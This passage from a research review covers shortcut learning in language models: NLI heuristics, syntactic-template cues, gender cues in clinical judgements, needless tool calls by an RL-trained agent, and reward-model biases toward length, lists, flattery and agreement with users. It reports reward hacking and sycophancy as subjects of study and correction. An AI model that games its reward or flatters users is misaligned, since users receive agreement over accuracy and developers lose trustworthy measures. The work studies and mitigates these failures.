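|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary MNLI** | 85.6% | 81.3% | 57.8% | 70.9% |
| **HANS, overlap misleads** | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 66.2% |
| **HANS, subsequence misleads** | 73.5% | 61.3% | 3.1% | 54.0% |
| **HANS, constituent misleads** | 80.0% | 94.0% | 1.6% | 38.4% |
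| **Irrelevant negation** | 54.3% | 58.3% | 45.2% | 58.5% |
| **Repeated phrases** | 67.4% | 75.2% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
| **Biblical style** | 70.0% | 69.3% | 50.8% | 57.9% |

GPT-4 and McCoy's BERT were about equally accurate on ordinary MNLI, but GPT-4 did far better on HANS, where BERT scored at most 16% on any kind of misleading pair. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's suggestion that a large model should do better with few or no examples of a task. But HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4's training data may have included it.

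Adding text with negation still lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points. Some of this loss may come from the strangeness of the added text, because the repeated phrases without negation lowered accuracy by 18 points.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, both with and without examples in the prompt, but their results support this only for prompts with examples. With examples, accuracy on misleading overlap fell from 75.3% for Llama 2 7B to 48.5% for 13B and 3.6% for 70B, and the 70B model answered "entailment" to almost every HANS pair. Without examples, the 70B model did about as well as the 7B model on misleading overlap and better on the other two parts of HANS, where the 13B model did worst. Rajaee's group had also found that a few examples could bias a model towards entailment, so the examples may contribute more to the problem than model size.

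Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama 2 70B on every test but gave mixed results for GPT-4. A model can also state a shortcut in its reasoning and still follow it. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers", Google's Gemini Pro wrote that the two were identical and answered "entailment". The models also reported much more confidence than their accuracy justified, so users could not have relied on it to catch these errors.

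These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and they reasoned at length only when prompted to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. Results from prompting do not reliably predict the effect of that training.

### Grammar tied to subject matter

Most of the cues in Shortcut Suite came from earlier research on NLI. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a new cue, a link between a question's grammar and its subject area. They represent grammar as a *syntactic template*, a sequence of parts of speech. If most training questions with the grammar of "Where is Paris located?" concern geography, a model might respond to that grammar by naming a country. In their example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

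To test whether models can learn such a link, they built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The wording was vague so that it would not reveal the subject area, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained three sizes of the open language model OLMo 2 on these examples, then tested each fact with its own template and with one from another subject area. The table shows accuracy for both.

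| Test wording | 1B, own → other | 7B, own → other | 13B, own → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As in training** | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| **Synonyms** | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| **Antonyms** | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| **Random words, same parts of speech** | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| **Paraphrase with different grammar** | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

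Using another subject area's template cut accuracy to roughly half its level on the training wording, and the largest model lost the most. Larger models did better on paraphrases within the same subject area, however. Replacing words with their antonyms hardly changed accuracy, so the models made little use of what the sentence said about the two names. But the low scores for random words show that the sequence of parts of speech alone was not enough.

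The vague wording also makes the errors harder to interpret. "Marie Curie is associated with" could end with a country, a prize or an occupation, and the template may have been the only sign of which answer the test counted as correct. The experiment shows that models can learn to use grammar this way and that greater size doesn't prevent it, but not that they would follow grammar when clear wording pointed to a different answer.

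Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models with instructions from FlanV2, a collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of templates. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, replacing words in the instructions with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | Familiar templates | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B** | 85% | 48% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 100% | 44% |
| **GPT-4o** | 69% | 36% |
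| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 33% | 33% |

On an NLI task, the first three models lost between 15 and 31 points, and Llama 4 lost only 3.

These drops are weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment. The researchers could not see exactly which templates each model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for an input if the model answered correctly with its original wording. This means the model had already failed on that input with the unfamiliar templates, and it would probably fail again with synonyms substituted. Any model that is sensitive to wording would show a drop. Many of the scores are also simple fractions, such as 1/3, 5/6 and 7/8, which suggests that very few prompts were used.

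OLMo 2 was the only model known to have been trained on the two tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models. They also found that a template from another task could change how often a model refused a request, as well as its accuracy.

### Inferences from medical records

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) cites an earlier study by Sakib and colleagues (2025) in which language models inferred drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. Clinical notes often record all three together. The models could have learned the link from medical text or from ordinary writing about people's habits, and we can't tell which from their answers.

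In a 2026 study, Sakib and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read hospital discharge summaries and judge whether each patient had a given disease. They then changed a single gender word and left the clinical evidence the same. This changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on which of 16 diseases they asked about. An unstable model might change some answers after any one-word edit, so repeating the test with another irrelevant word would help show how much of this is due to gender.

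The correction works without anyone naming the cue. It measures which answer the model favours at successive layers, and how strongly. If the preference grows, the method reinforces it. If the model favours "yes" from early on but the preference does not grow, the method pushes against it. If the early and late layers disagree, it leaves the answer alone. This fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The share of answers that depended on the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. The method therefore reduced reliance on an unnamed cue, but much of that reliance remained.

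Asking the same model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of its errors but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong. Together with the mixed results for GPT-4, this suggests that prompting for more reasoning is not a reliable remedy, at least for models not trained to reason.

### Needless searches by an agent

An agent can rely on a shortcut when it chooses an action and still give the right final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

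In separate runs, Yang and colleagues attached one of three cues to all the factual questions: an instruction to put the answer between tags, a source label that looked like a web-index number, or the word "reference" in brackets. They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the same cue. Because each problem stayed the same, the difference in how often the agent searched measures the cue's effect. The problems came from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

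| Cue | DeepMath, searches without → with cue | GSM8K, searches without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer format** | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| **Web-index label** | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| **"Reference"** | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

A developer who checked only final answers could miss this. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, even though the agent searched on 40% of the problems when the label was present. The answer-format cue did more harm, reducing accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

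When Yang and colleagues attached code-related cues, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics problems, they saw no similar effect. They think this is because the agent hardly improved at mathematics during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. On this account, a cue can become linked to a tool only once the agent has learned to use the tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered. When they attached the code cues to the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the agent probably also relied on associations from earlier training.

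If this explanation is right, agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they become more capable, but the evidence is thin. It comes from two tasks and a single run of 30 training steps for each condition. The shortcut also depended on a strong correlation. The answer-format cue raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but had no effect when 70% were.

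Yang and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agent lost half a point for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary for answering the question. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems with a cue, and it was generally about as accurate as an agent trained without cues.

This approach could work against unknown cues because the designer specifies when a tool is needed and doesn't have to list the reasons an agent might use it wrongly. But Yang and colleagues report results for the new reward only on mathematics problems. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would also do well on those problems, so the method needs a test on questions that require a search.

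### How style becomes part of the score

For open-ended answers, nobody can write a simple program to check whether the model is right. Developers instead train a *reward model* to give each answer a number. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. In the usual formula, the probability that answer 1 is better depends on the difference between the two scores:

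$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The reward model then scores new answers while developers train a language model to produce higher-scoring ones.

Length can become a shortcut because thorough answers are often long, and formatting can become one because people often like lists. Agreement can also become a shortcut. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that if annotators consistently choose answers such as "Yes, you are correct", the reward model learns to favour agreement over accuracy.

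*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines four reward models and the public collection of preferences on which they were all trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

A language model made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across five features, their preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. They disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too.

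When two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus for lists makes the list win every time, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models greatly exaggerated the annotators' preference. These tests show which way a feature shifts the score, but not how large a difference in quality it could outweigh.

Three newer general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar problems as judges. They preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, but the figures aren't broken down by model, so they don't show whether reasoning helped.

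Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on pairs of answers in which the one with more of the unwanted feature was labelled worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall score on a standard benchmark did not drop. Augmentation therefore helped with named features here too, though most of the disagreement remained.

### Newer reward models and reversed biases

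*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared an older reward model, based on DeBERTa, with four newer ones. In one test, each model chose between a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. The older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, overcorrected towards brevity and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

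The newer models agreed with users' mistakes less often, but still made many errors. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The older model sided with the user 63% of the time, and the newer ones between 24% and 58%. Size seems to have helped in the one direct comparison, between two models from the same family with the same reward training. The 0.6-billion-parameter model accepted 43% of the wrong suggestions, and the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 24%. The larger model also agreed more often when the user was right (96% compared with 84%).

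To correct length bias, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal representation of concise correct answers from that of long ones. This gives a direction **p**, which they scaled to length 1 and removed from the representation **h** of every answer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The correction reduced length bias in both directions, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the models' preference for confident wording and, in three of the five models, for answers in certain positions. The method failed for agreement with the user, because any correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. Agreement with the user, like negation in NLI, is sometimes a good reason for an answer.

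### What happens to the other biases

Lamparth and Fein also led *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a study of whether correcting one bias makes others worse. The team trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to produce answers that a reward model scored highly, and subtracted a penalty from the score for every token (a word or part of a word). They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

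| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Average length in tokens** | 204 | 170 |
| **Average stated confidence** | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| **How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance)** | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| **Accuracy on open trivia questions** | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to the user showed no statistically significant change. The penalty shortened answers as intended but made the model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Shortening answers may also contribute more directly, since hedging takes words and a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact.

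The opposite can happen too. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM, on five style features. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after a simple length penalty, on pairs in which the better answer had less of each feature.

| Feature | FsfairX | FsfairX, length penalty | GRM | GRM, length penalty |
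|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 77.9% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| **Number of paragraphs** | 75.6% | 86.6% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| **Word overlap with the question** | 82.5% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| **Exclamation marks** | 71.1% | 77.3% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Correcting length alone clearly helped FsfairX on the other three features. The results for GRM were smaller and mixed, and a more elaborate length correction lowered GRM's accuracy on the first two rows. The rows overlap, because a shorter answer usually has fewer paragraphs, so the four gains are not independent. Still, they show that correcting one bias does not necessarily strengthen the others.

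A simple model can produce both outcomes. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. In theory, the best balance changes the original probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* according to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_ref is the original model, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the original model's answers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward gives one point for each unit of either, and β is 1. The table shows the averages after training.

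| Correlation between length and confidence | Both rewarded | Reward for length removed |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | Length 0.5, confidence 0.5 | Length −0.5, confidence 1.0 |
| **+0.5** | Length 1.5, confidence 1.5 | Length 0.5, confidence 1.0 |

In the first row, long answers tend to hedge, so the reward for length had been limiting the gain in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the gain, although the reward for confidence has not changed. In the second row, long answers tend to be confident, so removing the reward for length reduces both length and confidence. The effect on confidence therefore depends on how length and confidence are correlated in the language model's own answers.

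Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model and the test answers the same and varies only the original language model.

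They also re-tested a published length correction that reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But after the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers among those to the same prompt, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

To test whether a reward correction works, researchers can use the corrected reward to train a language model, or to select its answers, and then measure correctness along with several features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough of this evidence to confirm success. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the resulting language model, but the studies did not report the necessary measurements of side effects. The studies of the remaining 13 did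 not measure the effect on the language model's quality. The review therefore provides little evidence about how often correcting one bias worsens another, because most studies did not check.

### Correcting several features together

Shinoda and colleagues also tried to correct for all their features at once. They found the units inside each reward model whose activity most closely followed length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks or bold text, and set them to their median values. This changed less than 2% of the units and had little effect on the reward models' accuracy. FsfairX did slightly worse when the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

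The corrected scores were still useful for training. A Llama model trained with FsfairX won 49.7% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers without a correction, 51.2% with all five features corrected and 46.9% with the length penalty. After an adjustment for length, the length penalty did best, with 44.0% compared with 39.5% for the five-feature correction. GPT-4 Turbo also judged these comparisons, and a bias toward long answers could explain part of the difference.

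Another approach restricts what a reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the score from a rubric, a list of named behaviours with a weight for each. The learned weight on flattery and undue agreement was positive, even though the training preferences came from a model following written principles that discourage both. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could penalise the behaviour directly, which made the score less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

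The rubric also gives the reward model less opportunity to learn a cue that isn't on the list. This helps against unknown shortcuts, since nobody has to discover a cue to exclude it. But a cue can still affect the score indirectly if the person or model rating the listed behaviours relies on it.
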